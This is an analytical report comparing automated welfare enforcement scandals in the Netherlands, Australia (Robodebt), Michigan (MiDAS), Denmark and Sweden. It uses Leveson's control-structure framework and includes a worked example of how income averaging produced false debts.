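# Recurring control failures in automated welfare enforcement scandals

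## What is being compared, and what is a control structure?

Welfare enforcement is the part of a benefit system that checks whether people receive what the law allows, reclaims overpayments, and punishes fraud. Between about 2005 and 2025, benefit agencies in several rich countries handed parts of this work to software. Some programs calculated debts and others ranked recipients for investigation. One, in Michigan, decided by itself that a person had committed fraud. In the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan, the agencies accused tens or hundreds of thousands of people without good grounds, and court cases, public inquiries and compensation followed. In Rotterdam, Denmark and Sweden, the dispute is mostly about which people the software selected for investigation.

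An overpayment is any amount above what a person was entitled to, whatever the reason. Error is an honest mistake by the claimant or the agency, while fraud requires intent. One Dutch childminding agency claimed benefit on its clients' behalf without telling them that they had to pay part of the cost themselves. A court sent its director to prison for forgery and fraud, but the tax authority still reclaimed the overpayments from the parents, although the director had committed the fraud. When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed its own fraud findings, staff first asked whether the agency had paid the claimant too much, and only if so whether the claimant had tried to cheat.

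In this report, a false accusation is a finding of debt or fraud against someone who did not owe the money or did not commit the fraud. Wrongful selection for an investigation is a separate, lesser harm, because the investigator may find nothing and close the file.

### The six cases

| Case | Agency | Years | Kind of system | People affected | How it ended | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
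| Dutch childcare benefits scandal | Tax and Customs Administration | 2005–2019 | Strict recovery rules, an anti-fraud team and a risk-scoring model | About 26,000 parents falsely accused | Top administrative court changed course in 2019; cabinet resigned in 2021 | Strong on false accusation, weaker on the software's share |
| Rotterdam's risk model | City of Rotterdam | 2017–2021 | Risk scoring by machine learning | Roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a year; no count of false accusations | City stopped using it after criticism from auditors | Audit and journalism, on selection |
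| Robodebt | Services Australia | 2015–2019 | Automatic debt calculation | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | Agency halted it in 2019 as a court case came to a head | Strong: court findings and a Royal Commission |
| MiDAS | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency | 2013–2015 | Automatic fraud findings and penalties | Up to about 44,000 false fraud findings | Agency ended computer-only findings in 2015; settlement in 2024 | Strong: the agency's own review |
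| Udbetaling Danmark's models | Udbetaling Danmark | 2010s onward | Risk scoring | No count of false accusations | In use at the time of critical research in 2024 | Advocacy research, on selection |
| Swedish risk profile | Social Insurance Agency | 2010s onward | Risk scoring | No count of false accusations | In use at the time of press reports in 2024 | Journalism, on selection |

The Dutch scandal concerns an allowance that covers part of the cost of childcare. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the number of families wrongly accused of fraud at more than 26,000; other accounts give a similar number, but of parents rather than families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. It is less certain how much of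 the harm came from software. Dobbe gives software a central role because the tax authority used a risk classification system. But an anti-fraud team also pursued all the clients of suspect childminding agencies together, and the authority could reclaim a whole allowance over a missing signature, neither of which required an algorithm.

Rotterdam is a separate, municipal case. The city scored people on social assistance with a machine-learning model and used the scores to choose some of them for re-examination. The evidence comes from city auditors and from journalists who later analysed the model. It concerns who was likely to be investigated and does not establish how many people lost money they were entitled to.

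Robodebt is the popular name for the scheme Australia's social security agency used from July 2015 to reclaim alleged overpayments. It inferred debts from tax records by income averaging, which spreads income earned over a long period evenly across shorter benefit periods, regardless of what the person earned in each. On 19 November 2019 the agency announced that it would stop raising debts this way. Eight days later, in a Federal Court test case brought by a Ms Amato, the Commonwealth conceded that her debt was invalid. A class action settled for A$112 million in 2021. The claimants reopened it after a Royal Commission brought out new evidence, and the court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than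 A$2.4 billion.

Published figures for the number of people affected range from 373,000 to more than 500,000, mostly because they measure different things. According to *Supplementary submission by the Commonwealth Ombudsman* (Manthorpe, 2020), the government promised in May 2020 to refund or cancel 470,000 debts. One person could have several debts, but the Australian Times reported this as 470,000 people. The "more than 440,000 people" in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* is close to the court's figure. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement, found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against approximately 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. *Government to repay $721 million generated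 via robodebt* (Ormsby, 2020) reported 373,000 people when the government announced the refunds, which was probably an early estimate of those who had paid.

The highest figure, "more than 500,000 victims", comes from a government statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It may include people whose debts were not based on averaging at all. The class action had about 648,000 members, and Murphy noted that officials had worked out the debts of some 202,000 of them largely from payslips, bank statements and similar records.

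The best count of people with unlawful debts is 433,000. These debts were unlawful because the Commonwealth had no proper basis for demanding the money, but some of these people may still have been somewhat overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a category for people whose debt, after officials recalculated it using other evidence, equalled or exceeded what the Commonwealth had already taken. The number who owed nothing is therefore probably smaller than 433,000.

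The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment insurance. From October 2013 to August 2015 it identified suspected fraud and assessed penalties, often without staff involvement. The state's unemployment agency stopped the computer-only findings in August 2015, and a legal agreement made that change binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). In a second suit, the state court approved a US$20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). A little over 3,000 people share it, according to the plaintiffs' law firm (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). A 2019 ruling had excluded everyone from whom the state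 first collected money before 9 March 2015, according to Legal News.

The often quoted 93 per cent error rate for MiDAS comes from a partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. In the agency's larger, completed review, staff reversed the fraud findings in 85 per cent (about 34,000) of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone. WCMU's *State unemployment fraud review vindicates over 44-thousand* (2017) reported that 44,000 people had been falsely accused. That figure presumably includes findings in which an investigator had some part, and it may count cases rather than people. The review treated overpayment and fraud as separate questions, so a claimant cleared of fraud could still owe money.

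Udbetaling Danmark is the Danish authority that pays out pensions, housing support and other benefits. It uses models to flag recipients for fraud checks. Amnesty International's 2024 research, the main critical account of these models, concerns surveillance and the risk of discrimination. Nothing on the scale of the Australian or Michigan false debts has come to light in Denmark.

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a risk profile to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefit to care for a sick child. Journalists reported in 2024 that the profile selected some groups, including women, more often than others. This is evidence of unequal selection, but it does not show how many innocent parents then lost money.

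### Orders, feedback and the picture in between

A tax office in the Netherlands and a computer in Michigan look very different, so comparing them requires a description that fits both. Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who studies accidents in aviation and other complex systems, offers one with the idea of a control structure, which is the arrangement of bodies that give orders, the processes they steer and the information they get back.

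In a housing benefit system, for example, parliament sets an income limit, a ministry turns the law into instructions, and a local office pays a cleaner 300 euros a month. The office's order is the instruction to pay, or perhaps later a demand for repayment. The controlled process is the payment of the benefit to a person whose rent and wages keep changing. Feedback is information about results that reaches a body able to change what it is doing, such as the cleaner's income reports, her complaint or a tribunal's ruling on her appeal. The office uses this information to maintain a process model, which is its picture of her situation, for instance that she earns 1,200 euros a month. It acts on this model because it cannot see her wages directly. If her employer cuts her hours in March and the office hears of it in June, the payments in between will be wrong, even if every clerk and every program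 did what they should.

The same arrangement repeats higher up, where the ministry steers the office and has its own process model. If the ministry receives monthly figures for money recovered but none for demands that tribunals overturned, it will believe that the recovery drive is going well.

Leveson distinguishes a loss, the harm to prevent, from a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to a loss when other conditions are bad. In the cleaner's case, the loss would be eviction, the hazard is that the office is deducting a debt nobody has checked, and the bad condition is that she has no savings. The analysis concentrates on hazards because the office can stop deducting unchecked debts but cannot give her savings.

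An unsafe control action is an order given, withheld, mistimed or prolonged in a way that creates a hazard. The office might demand money that the cleaner does not owe, or fail to suspend the demand while she appeals. It might send the demand before she has had time to answer a letter, or keep deducting money after it should have stopped. Manthorpe describes a real case of the last kind. Services Australia had frozen one person's averaged debt, but it kept deducting money for a different debt after that debt was paid off, and the surplus automatically went towards the frozen debt.

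Engineers have traditionally explained accidents by looking for a part that broke or an operator who made a mistake. Leveson claims that accidents also come from inadequate control, where each part works as specified but the system as a whole still reaches a state that should have been prevented. The first lesson in Dobbe's summary of her work is "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

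Robodebt fits the claim well, because the software averaged incomes and compared them as its designers intended. Michigan fits only partly, because part of its system, MiDAS, was broken. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed. But the fault lasted for close to two years with no active human oversight, and a working check on the results should have caught it far sooner.

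System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is Leveson's method for finding such hazards, preferably before anything has happened. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards, and decide what belongs to the system.
2. Draw the control structure, with its orders and its feedback.
3. Go through each order and ask when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or prolonging it would be unsafe.
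4. Work out how each unsafe order could come about, for example through out-of-date records or an appeal result that never reaches the people who write the rules.

Analysts have begun to use it on benefit systems. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess eligibility for welfare.

The weakness of this vocabulary is that almost any failure can be called inadequate control in hindsight. A claim that the same failures recur therefore needs to be stated so that evidence could contradict it.

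### Four patterns, and what their absence would look like

Accounts of these scandals tend to mention the same four features. All six systems drew attention because somebody found fault with them, so finding the features in every one would show that they recur, but not that they cause failure.

The fraud mandate is a political instruction to find and recover wrongly paid benefits, often with a savings target. A case has this mandate if the instruction preceded or accompanied the system. Robodebt clearly meets this test. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reproduces a preface in which Commissioner Catherine Holmes described public servants ready "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The mandate is absent if a programme began for another reason, such as clearing a backlog, or if the agency had to search for underpayments as hard as for overpayments.

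A reversed burden of proof means that the recipient must, by law or in practice, disprove a debt or fraud that the agency has not proved. Robodebt's letters asked people to confirm or update their income, and warned that otherwise the agency would rely on the tax data and might raise a debt. A request for payslips alone does not reverse the burden, since every means-tested benefit requires documents. The pattern is absent if the agency responds to silence by making further enquiries, for instance with the employer, and demands no repayment until it has evidence for the period in question.

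Opacity means that affected people cannot find out that a system judged them, on what data and by what rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) in effect set a test for its absence when it recommended a clear path to review, a plain-language notice on the department's website that it uses automation and how the process works, and business rules open to independent experts. Publication alone would not pass this test. De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's Court of Auditors examined the city's public register of algorithms and could not tell whom the register was supposed to inform.

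A case counts as slow external correction only if the change came from a body outside the agency, such as a court, an auditor or the press, and came long after a clear warning. In Australia the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017, and the agency kept using it for another two and a half years. The pattern is absent if an agency notices the problem in its own error counts or acts on the first adverse rulings. Michigan is a doubtful case. Its agency stopped the computer-only findings in August 2015, well before the 2017 agreement required it to, but claimants had gone to court that same year.

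## How did catching fraud become the goal of these systems?

Benefit agencies are supposed to pay people what the law allows, but they can pay too much or too little. In the countries compared here, political attention went mostly to overpayments, which public debate tended to treat as fraud. Australia has the clearest record of how this concern shaped an agency's daily work, because a Royal Commission could compel the government to hand over its internal papers.

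### Australia: the savings came first

The Liberal-National Coalition won the Australian election in September 2013 with budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. Its leader, Tony Abbott, had told a newspaper that he wanted to instruct public servants from the first day rather than rely on them to tell him how to carry out a policy. In July 2014 the social services minister, Kevin Andrews, proposed a committee to plan how to recover money the public owed the government. The committee was to examine ideas including data matching, online self-service and private debt collectors. Andrews's successor, Scott Morrison, said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

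According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, employees of the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, came up with Robodebt at a time when ministers wanted savings and a tough line. Officials sent Morrison and the human services minister a proposal in February 2015. Morrison signed it on 20 February, and by 3 March officials had a draft ready for the budget.

The May 2015 budget placed Robodebt in a package called Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from matching tax records against the income people had declared. Another part of the package brought in federal police officers to pursue welfare fraud. The income matching looked for overpayments, which can result from honest mistakes, but the Royal Commission found that the government often mentioned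 the two measures together, and that this was not a coincidence. *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, a 2021 study of 114 public documents on Robodebt, quotes the minister Alan Tudge warning people with overpayment debts that "we'll find you, we'll track you down" and that they might end up in prison.

The March 2015 draft projected 866,857 reviews and gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 per review. This forecast in effect treated a mismatch between two records as a sign of a debt, although a mismatch does not have to mean an overpayment. Staff had also been reviewing about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand, choosing the largest and most suspicious, and the Royal Commission thought these reviews had probably already recovered most of the money. Most of the 866,857 were therefore cases that the department had earlier ranked as less promising.

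The forecast also determined how the scheme would work. Staff who had handled 20,000 files a year could not handle hundreds of thousands in the same way, and hiring more would have used up the savings. So the department planned to run almost the whole process online. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters and told staff to send callers to the website. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. The department still launched the online system nationally in September 2016, without properly evaluating the pilots.

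In the 2016 election campaign the government promised a crackdown on welfare fraud and raised its target for recovering overpayments to A$2.3 billion, according to *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (2021). The department's risk plan for the online system listed only one risk, a lack of resources, and did not mention possible harm to recipients. Managers dismissed concerns that employees raised before the launch. The government also extended the scheme from three financial years to eight in two half-yearly budget updates.

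### The Netherlands and Michigan: enforcement that earns its keep

In the spring of 2013, Dutch television news reported that organised groups had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register an address, claim housing and healthcare allowances, and go home. The "Bulgarian fraud" put the junior finance minister under heavy pressure in parliament, where parties across the spectrum wanted a harder line. The tax authority set up new anti-fraud teams that year, and the government expected the extra enforcement to recover more than it cost. A team funded on that basis has trouble justifying its budget if it finds little fraud, even when it has searched thoroughly and there was little to find.

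Unlike the Bulgarian claimants, the parents in the childcare scandal lived in the country, and most of them had children in actual childcare. The demand for toughness moved from one allowance to another, and from organised deception to families who might have made a mistake on a form. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, reports that the tax authority demanded the money back and also imposed fines of up to 100 per cent of the supposed fraud.

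But the 2013 affair cannot be the mandate's only origin. Bouwmeester dates the wrongful treatment of parents from 2012, a year before the television reports. He also cites research on a shift that began in the early 1990s towards social security law with more conditions and harsher punishments. The affair probably gave more money and political cover to an approach the tax authority was already taking.

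In Michigan, press accounts describe two financial pressures. The unemployment agency laid off hundreds of employees, about a third of its staff, around the time MiDAS took over much of their work. Fraud penalties, which could reach four times the overpayment, brought the state tens of millions of dollars. Bouwmeester, drawing on the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, says that the state used the system to check eligibility and so reduce social spending, and that some people had to repay as much as US$187,000.

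Penalty income gives an agency a reason not to look closely at its own findings. But it is weaker evidence than Australia's written savings forecast, because it shows a motive and not that anyone acted on it. The agency also stopped making computer-only findings before it had to, which is evidence against the idea that officials were running MiDAS mainly for the revenue.

### Denmark and Sweden: wider powers and uncertain estimates

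Denmark's parliament created Udbetaling Danmark in 2010 to centralize benefit work that municipalities had done separately and to make it more efficient, not to fight fraud. *Udbetaling Danmarks systematiske overvågning* (Eiriksson, 2019), an analysis for the Danish legal think tank Justitia, traces how the agency's powers grew.

When the authority began work in 2012, the law already let it obtain financial information about claimants, their spouses and others in their households without their consent. It could get this information from other public bodies and unemployment funds and, in some cases, from banks and employers for spot checks. It could also compare registers, for example the population register with the register of buildings.

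A 2015 act then created the Joint Data Unit, a section of Udbetaling Danmark that matches registers for its own checks and for those of the municipalities. The unit grew out of a municipal budget agreement between the government and the municipalities, so here too the search for wrongly paid benefits arose from public finance policy. The act also extended some data sharing to people the authorities only presumed were living with a claimant. Parliament widened the powers again in 2017 and 2018.

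In 2018 the Danish employment minister, Troels Lund Poulsen, proposed adding people's electricity use to the data matching to find claimants who gave a false address. He dropped the proposal after experts, including Justitia, objected that it was disproportionate and its legal basis unclear. Parliament and the press can therefore stop a fraud measure before it affects anyone, at least when the government proposes it in public and ordinary people can easily picture what it would mean.

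In Sweden, the Social Insurance Agency's own fraud estimates became one of the main justifications for its algorithms and for keeping them secret. The agency published the estimates in its annual reports, and newspapers repeated them. Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom that worked with the daily Svenska Dagbladet, found that the agency had counted cases as fraud without checking whether the mistakes were intentional. A parent who accidentally entered the wrong date could therefore add to the fraud estimate in the same way as a parent who lied.

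Lighthouse Reports also found that few of the agency's fraud allegations reached court, and that courts seldom found intent in those that did. Some of the remaining cases may still have been fraud, since criminal courts demand strong evidence and many weak or small cases never get that far. Court results therefore give a low estimate of fraud, and the agency's method gives a high one. The agency refused to release basic statistics on how it had reached its estimates, which made it hard for outsiders to narrow that range.

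### How much of the claimed fraud was there?

The figures that politicians and agencies used can be set beside what reviews, courts or finished cases later confirmed.

| Country | Claim or expectation | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$1.7 billion saved over five years | At least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts; a net cost to the government of A$565 million |
| Michigan | 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone | Staff let about 15 per cent of them stand |
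| Denmark | DKK 5–10 billion a year lost to fraud and error together | DKK 552 million in repayment claims and future savings in 2018 |
| Sweden | Fraud on a large scale | Few cases in court, and few findings of intent |

Michigan's comparison is the cleanest because agency staff reviewed the same cases that the software had decided. In Australia, the evidence before the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme was that welfare fraud was tiny, but this doesn't show how much the agency had overpaid by mistake. The net cost is the Royal Commission's figure as reported in *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party. It predates the second class action settlement, so the eventual cost is higher.

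The Danish figures are harder to interpret. The high estimate comes from a 2011 literature study, which put wrongful payments at 2 to 4 per cent of benefit spending, with considerable uncertainty. It covers deliberate fraud, honest mistakes by citizens and mistakes by the authorities. The DKK 552 million combines the results of the municipalities and Udbetaling Danmark, and includes future payments they expected to prevent. It equals 5 to 11 per cent of the estimate. Either the checks miss most wrongful payments or the estimate is too high, and we can't determine which from these figures.

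Udbetaling Danmark found relatively few cases through its own register matching. It regularly compared the data of the roughly 2.4 million people it paid benefits to, and sometimes that of their close relatives. In 2018 this led it to stop, change or reclaim a benefit in 1,094 cases, up from 705 the year before. In 2017 it reported about 25 people to the police. Eiriksson considers these results poor given how many people's data was matched. Her claim that benefit fraud and error are a much smaller problem than insurance fraud is less well supported. Insurers did detect more in 2017, DKK 594 million against 477 million for the benefit authorities. But the estimates she cites for the total are higher for benefits, with DKK 5–10 billion a year wrongly paid against about DKK 4.3 billion in insurance fraud, although the benefits figure includes honest mistakes.

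### Why the target distorts control

A savings target can lead an agency to count its mistakes as successes. Suppose an agency demands 1,000 dollars from a former student who does not owe it. She no longer has her payslips and is afraid of debt collectors, so she pays. The agency's accounts show 1,000 dollars recovered, as they would if the debt had been real. If she appeals and wins, the cancellation comes months later and probably goes to a different office. If she never appeals, nobody records a mistake. Managers who judge the programme by the money it recovers will therefore think it is working better when more people pay debts they do not owe.

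KL, the association of Danish municipalities, publishes the results of its members' benefit checks every year. Its *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025* reports a total effect of DKK 551 million, made up of DKK 111 million in repayment claims and DKK 440 million in future savings, meaning benefits that the municipalities expect not to pay because of a check. None of the tables counts claims that a municipality later withdrew or an appeal body overturned. A municipality that wrongly stopped someone's sickness benefit would add to the reported savings.

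The statistics give municipalities one useful kind of feedback, the hit rate, which is the share of cases that led to a repayment claim or a saving. It was 25 per cent for cases from the Joint Data Unit and 40 per cent for cases the municipalities started themselves. The unit supplied a third of all cases but only about a seventh of the money, which suggests that local staff who know the claimants are still better at finding overpayments than register matching is. However, wrongful repayment claims also count as hits, so the rate cannot show how often the money was really owed.

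Timing makes the distortion worse. Australia's government could include the expected savings in its 2015 budget, but the refunds came in 2020 and the last settlement in 2026. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies give the finance department, in writing, the assumptions and data behind any projected savings from compliance work so that it can test them. This might have exposed the false assumption that a mismatch was a debt. Agencies would also have to count cancelled debts as carefully as recovered ones to learn how many debts turned out to be false once the programme was running.

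### The case for control, and whether the mandate caused the harm

The agencies had good reasons to look for overpayments. Some of the people in the Australian class action did owe money. In Denmark, 42 per cent of the municipalities' cases on the three largest benefits in 2025 led to a claim or a saving. Auditors generally treat a payment above the legal entitlement as irregular even if nobody cheated, so they will criticise an agency that ignores overpayments. Public support is another reason. Eiriksson, a critic of the Danish system, accepts that a welfare state needs some control, and she writes that unjustified payments, especially those obtained by deliberate cheating, offend people's shared sense of justice.

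She objects to checking after the fact. She would prefer the authorities to check entitlement when someone applies and again when their circumstances change, so that fewer people build up a debt. The Danish results give her some support, since the municipalities now gain about four times as much from stopping payments as they claim back.

Whether the mandate caused the harm or only hastened it differs by country. The evidence that it was a cause is strongest in Australia. The department had matched tax data for years without a comparable wave of false debts, because staff checked each case and asked employers for details. In 2015 the law on entitlement and the source of the data stayed the same, but the savings expected were much larger, so the department removed the staff checks and relied on the tax figure when people did not reply.

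One objection to this account, from Morrison, is that income averaging was not new. In a March 2026 statement, he called it a longstanding practice and said that the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in Australia's federal government, had confirmed his evidence on the point. The Royal Commission agrees that the department had used averaging before. But the department had done so in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income, which is very different from applying it automatically to anyone who failed to explain a mismatch.

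The second objection is that a legal check should have stopped the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that Morrison signed in February 2015 said the law would need to change. By March the warning was gone, and the draft said no new law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that Mark Withnell, an official at the Department of Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Department of Social Services officers while they were preparing the cabinet submission. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the investigation cleared Morrison and blamed departmental shortcomings for his failure to notice the misleading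 advice.

The political demand was not enough by itself, and without the deception the legal objection might have stopped the scheme. The demand helps explain why someone would want the objection removed. A change in the law would have altered, years later, the basis on which people had received their benefits, and the Royal Commission was sure that parliament and the public would have resisted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission set out to examine only the conduct of six people at particular moments, not the scheme as a whole, so its findings leave the Royal Commission's account of the political climate mostly unchanged.

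In the Netherlands, the mandate seems to have accelerated the harm rather than caused it, since the harm began before the 2013 affair. In Michigan, a data import fault produced many of the false findings, and political demand does not explain that fault. The pressure to save money does help explain why so few staff were left to notice it.

Denmark is the strongest evidence against the idea that a fraud mandate by itself leads to mass false debts. It had such a mandate, growing legal powers and published savings, yet no mass false debts have come to light. One difference is that a data match in Denmark opens a case rather than creating a debt. In 2018 caseworkers at Udbetaling Danmark screened cases and took up 57 per cent of them for further investigation, and 44 per cent of the investigations ended with a change to the benefit. Sweden's agency also defends its system by saying that a human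 investigator always makes the final decision, though Lighthouse Reports found that parents could go without money while they waited for it. The comparison is incomplete because neither country has published a count of wrongful claims, and Australia's false debts also looked like savings until tribunals and courts examined them.

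## How did automatic calculation create false debts in Australia and Michigan?

In Australia and Michigan, a mismatch between two records could lead straight to a demand for money, whereas Danish authorities who find one open a case. The Australian and Michigan software compared two figures and, where they disagreed, divided one of them. The error at both agencies was in that division, which was a form of income averaging.

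### Robodebt: from tax record to debt notice

Australian employers report each worker's pay to the tax office as a total for the financial year, which runs from July to June. Officials call this Pay As You Go (PAYG) data. People on benefits report their own earnings to the benefit department every fortnight, because the law sets their entitlement separately for each fortnight. The department could therefore see the same wages as one annual figure and as up to 26 fortnightly figures.

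The scheme had five steps:

1. The department obtained the annual figure from the tax office and matched it to the person's benefit record.
2. Software compared the figure with the earnings the person had declared. If the tax figure was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported.
3. The department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation, which it wanted online.
4. If the person did not explain the difference, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income in each fortnight.
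5. The software recalculated the benefit on that income, and the department demanded back whatever it now appeared to have overpaid. It collected the money by deductions from current benefits or through private debt collectors.

The official accounts differ slightly on when the averaging happened. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) puts it before the letter, as the inference that the recipient had to rebut. Services Australia describes it as the method the agency used when differences remained unexplained. In both accounts, the averaged figure became a debt if the recipient did not provide a better one. The programme went through four versions under different names between 2015 and 2019, and the department paused it in January 2017 to fix problems with the online process.

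*Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*, in Accounting Times, quotes the Royal Commission as saying that under Robodebt, PAYG data became the "primary source" of information about earnings, and that the department could use the data to raise a debt even though it was "unconfirmed by the employer or the recipient".

### A worked example

Suppose a single woman is out of work from July to December 2012 and works from January to June 2013. She earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she works, or A$26,000 in total. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she receives about A$490 in Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment, and truthfully reports that she earned nothing, so she owes nothing.

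The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. It then applies the income test. Under the Social Security Act 1991, as it stood in 2012–13, a single person on Newstart could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Above that, each dollar up to A$250 took 50 cents off the payment, and each further dollar took off 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 therefore reduces the payment by:

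0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 250) = 94 + 450 = A$544

The reduction is larger than the payment itself, so her entitlement falls to zero.

| Per fortnight | July–December, out of work | January–June, in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$490 | A$0 |
| Correct entitlement | A$490 | A$0 |
| Entitlement after averaging | A$0 | A$0 |
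| Debt the software finds | A$490 | A$0 |

Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to A$6,370, all of the benefit she received. Her earnings did average A$1,000 a fortnight, but she did not earn that amount in any fortnight of the year.

The size of a false debt depends on how much the person earned in the rest of the year. At the rates used here, an average of A$910 a fortnight reduces the payment to zero, so anyone who earned more than about A$23,660 in the year would appear ineligible for any benefit. A person who earned A$13,000 during six months of work would average A$500 a fortnight over the year and appear to owe about half of the benefit from the other six months.

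### Which earnings patterns averaging fits

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount in all 26 fortnights. It also cannot create a debt for someone who earned less than A$1,612 in the year, because their fortnightly average would be below the A$62 exempt from the income test.

Averaging could make an honest person repay all of their benefits, but it understated the debts of some people who had hidden their earnings. Suppose a man earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights while on Newstart, declares none of it, and then spends the rest of the year without work or benefit. He is not entitled to any of the payments. The software would calculate his average income as A$500 a fortnight, and he would have to repay about A$244 of each fortnight's payment, which is half of what he owes.

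The people most at risk were those who moved between work and benefits within a single tax year, or whose hours varied. An expert witness to the Royal Commission, writing for Austaxpolicy, pointed to people without standard full-time hours and especially to students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who finishes a course in December and starts a full-time job in January has both a benefit and a salary in the same tax year, like the woman in the example. Many people need unemployment payments because their work has stopped or become irregular, so people on benefits are less likely than the general workforce to have the steady earnings that averaging requires.

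A single annual total is compatible with countless ways of distributing the money over 26 fortnights, so no better formula could have fixed the problem. To raise a debt, the department had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in a particular fortnight. According to a lawyer's argument reported in LSJ, a law society journal, nobody can reach that view from an annual figure. The Royal Commission found that averaging did not follow the income calculation method that the Social Security Act required and frequently gave inaccurate results.

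### MiDAS: from wage record to fraud finding

Michigan began developing its system with private contractors in 2011. According to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, the state's unemployment agency wanted the software to decide as much of the claims process as possible. The legal term for this is auto-adjudication.

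Most of the detailed evidence comes from this lawsuit, which several claimants brought against contractors and officials. The early court opinions describe the claimants' allegations, which judges must accept as true when deciding whether a case may proceed. Later opinions also draw on sworn testimony and internal documents, so they are stronger evidence.

*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes an automatic process that started with a flag, continued with a questionnaire and ended in a determination. The collection that followed was also largely automated.

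MiDAS generated the flag by comparing claimants' records with information from employers, other state agencies and the federal government. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, while the agency paid unemployment benefits by the week. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, a 2018 opinion by the same district court, describes the formula that connected the two as "income-spreading". The software divided a person's pay for the quarter by the number of weeks and assigned the result to every week.

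For example, a worker earns US$6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining seven. The formula assigns US$500 to each of the 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked during the seven weeks she claimed benefit. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period.

Robodebt raised a debt, while MiDAS also had to decide whether the claimant had meant to deceive the agency. It did this using logic trees, chains of conditions where each answer leads to the next condition or to a result. The agency sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, and the software recorded fraud if the claimant did not return it or gave certain answers. The Sixth Circuit's earlier ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), based on the claimants' allegations, describes a harsher rule, under which any affirmative answer led to a fraud finding. The 2023 account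 is probably safer to rely on because it comes from a later stage of the case.

A claimant's silence is poor evidence of intent, because someone who had moved or thought the claim was long closed would leave the same blank record as someone hiding something. An official with the file could at least have called the claimant or the employer to find out more.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud, or at least wanted them changed so that each finding would rest on substantial evidence. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, records that his advice was not followed, although it is unclear which of two directors received it. Geskey was a defendant, so he had reason to emphasise his objections. He admitted that he had never reviewed whether income spreading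 was legal. The head of the modernisation project testified that he and Geskey had looked into a supposed tendency to treat every overpayment as fraud and had not found one.

### What happened after a MiDAS finding

A fraud finding ended the person's benefit and triggered the penalty. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the finding became final and the case moved to collection. MiDAS then sent monthly notices, set up payment plans and started to intercept tax refunds. The agency could also take money from wages.

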